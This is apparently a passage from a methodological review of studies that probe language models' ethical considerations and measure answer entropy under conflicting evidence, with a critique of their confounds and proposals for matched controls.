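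Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities the two probes assign, and each *c* is the corresponding probe's confidence, 2 × |*p* − 0.5|. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a conflict score of 0.64. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.45 give only 0.045, because the second probability is close to 0.5.

For Mistral-7B, Xu and colleagues sampled ten answers to each scenario and calculated the entropy of the choices. Entropy was higher when the probes disagreed (*r* = 0.362, *p* = 0.004), and the correlations for two other models were similar (0.290 and 0.317). Competing ethical considerations may have made the answers less certain, or hard scenarios may have made the probes disagree and the answers vary. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for difficulty, so the result is ambiguous in the same way as a drop in confidence on syllogisms.

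One proposal is to control for several measures, including the model's margin between answers. But with two options, the margin largely determines how much sampled answers vary, so controlling for it would remove most of the correlation whichever explanation was right. A better control would be matched scenarios that differ only in whether duty and consequences conflict.

Their later checks also make it doubtful that the probes measured ethical considerations at all. Rewording a scenario often changed the probes' predictions, and steering along the probe directions changed whether the model preferred option A or B without making its ethical judgements more accurate. The probes also gave confident predictions on kinds of scenario where their accuracy was poor, so some of the disagreement may have come from using probes on scenarios they could not classify accurately.

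Conflict does not always go with higher entropy. Qi and Lerman also measured normalised entropy before and after showing models a claim that contradicted their stance on a health question. Qwen's entropy mostly fell, for example from 0.68 to 0.46 on whether blue-light glasses help with eye strain. Llama's entropy rose on some topics and fell on others.

These changes can't be compared with a confidence drop, because the baseline prompt had no new claim rather than one that agreed with the model. The second prompt also included the model's earlier answer and reasoning, which alone might have made the model more certain. A matched comparison would include that answer and reasoning in both prompts and change only whether the new claim supported or contradicted the model's stance.
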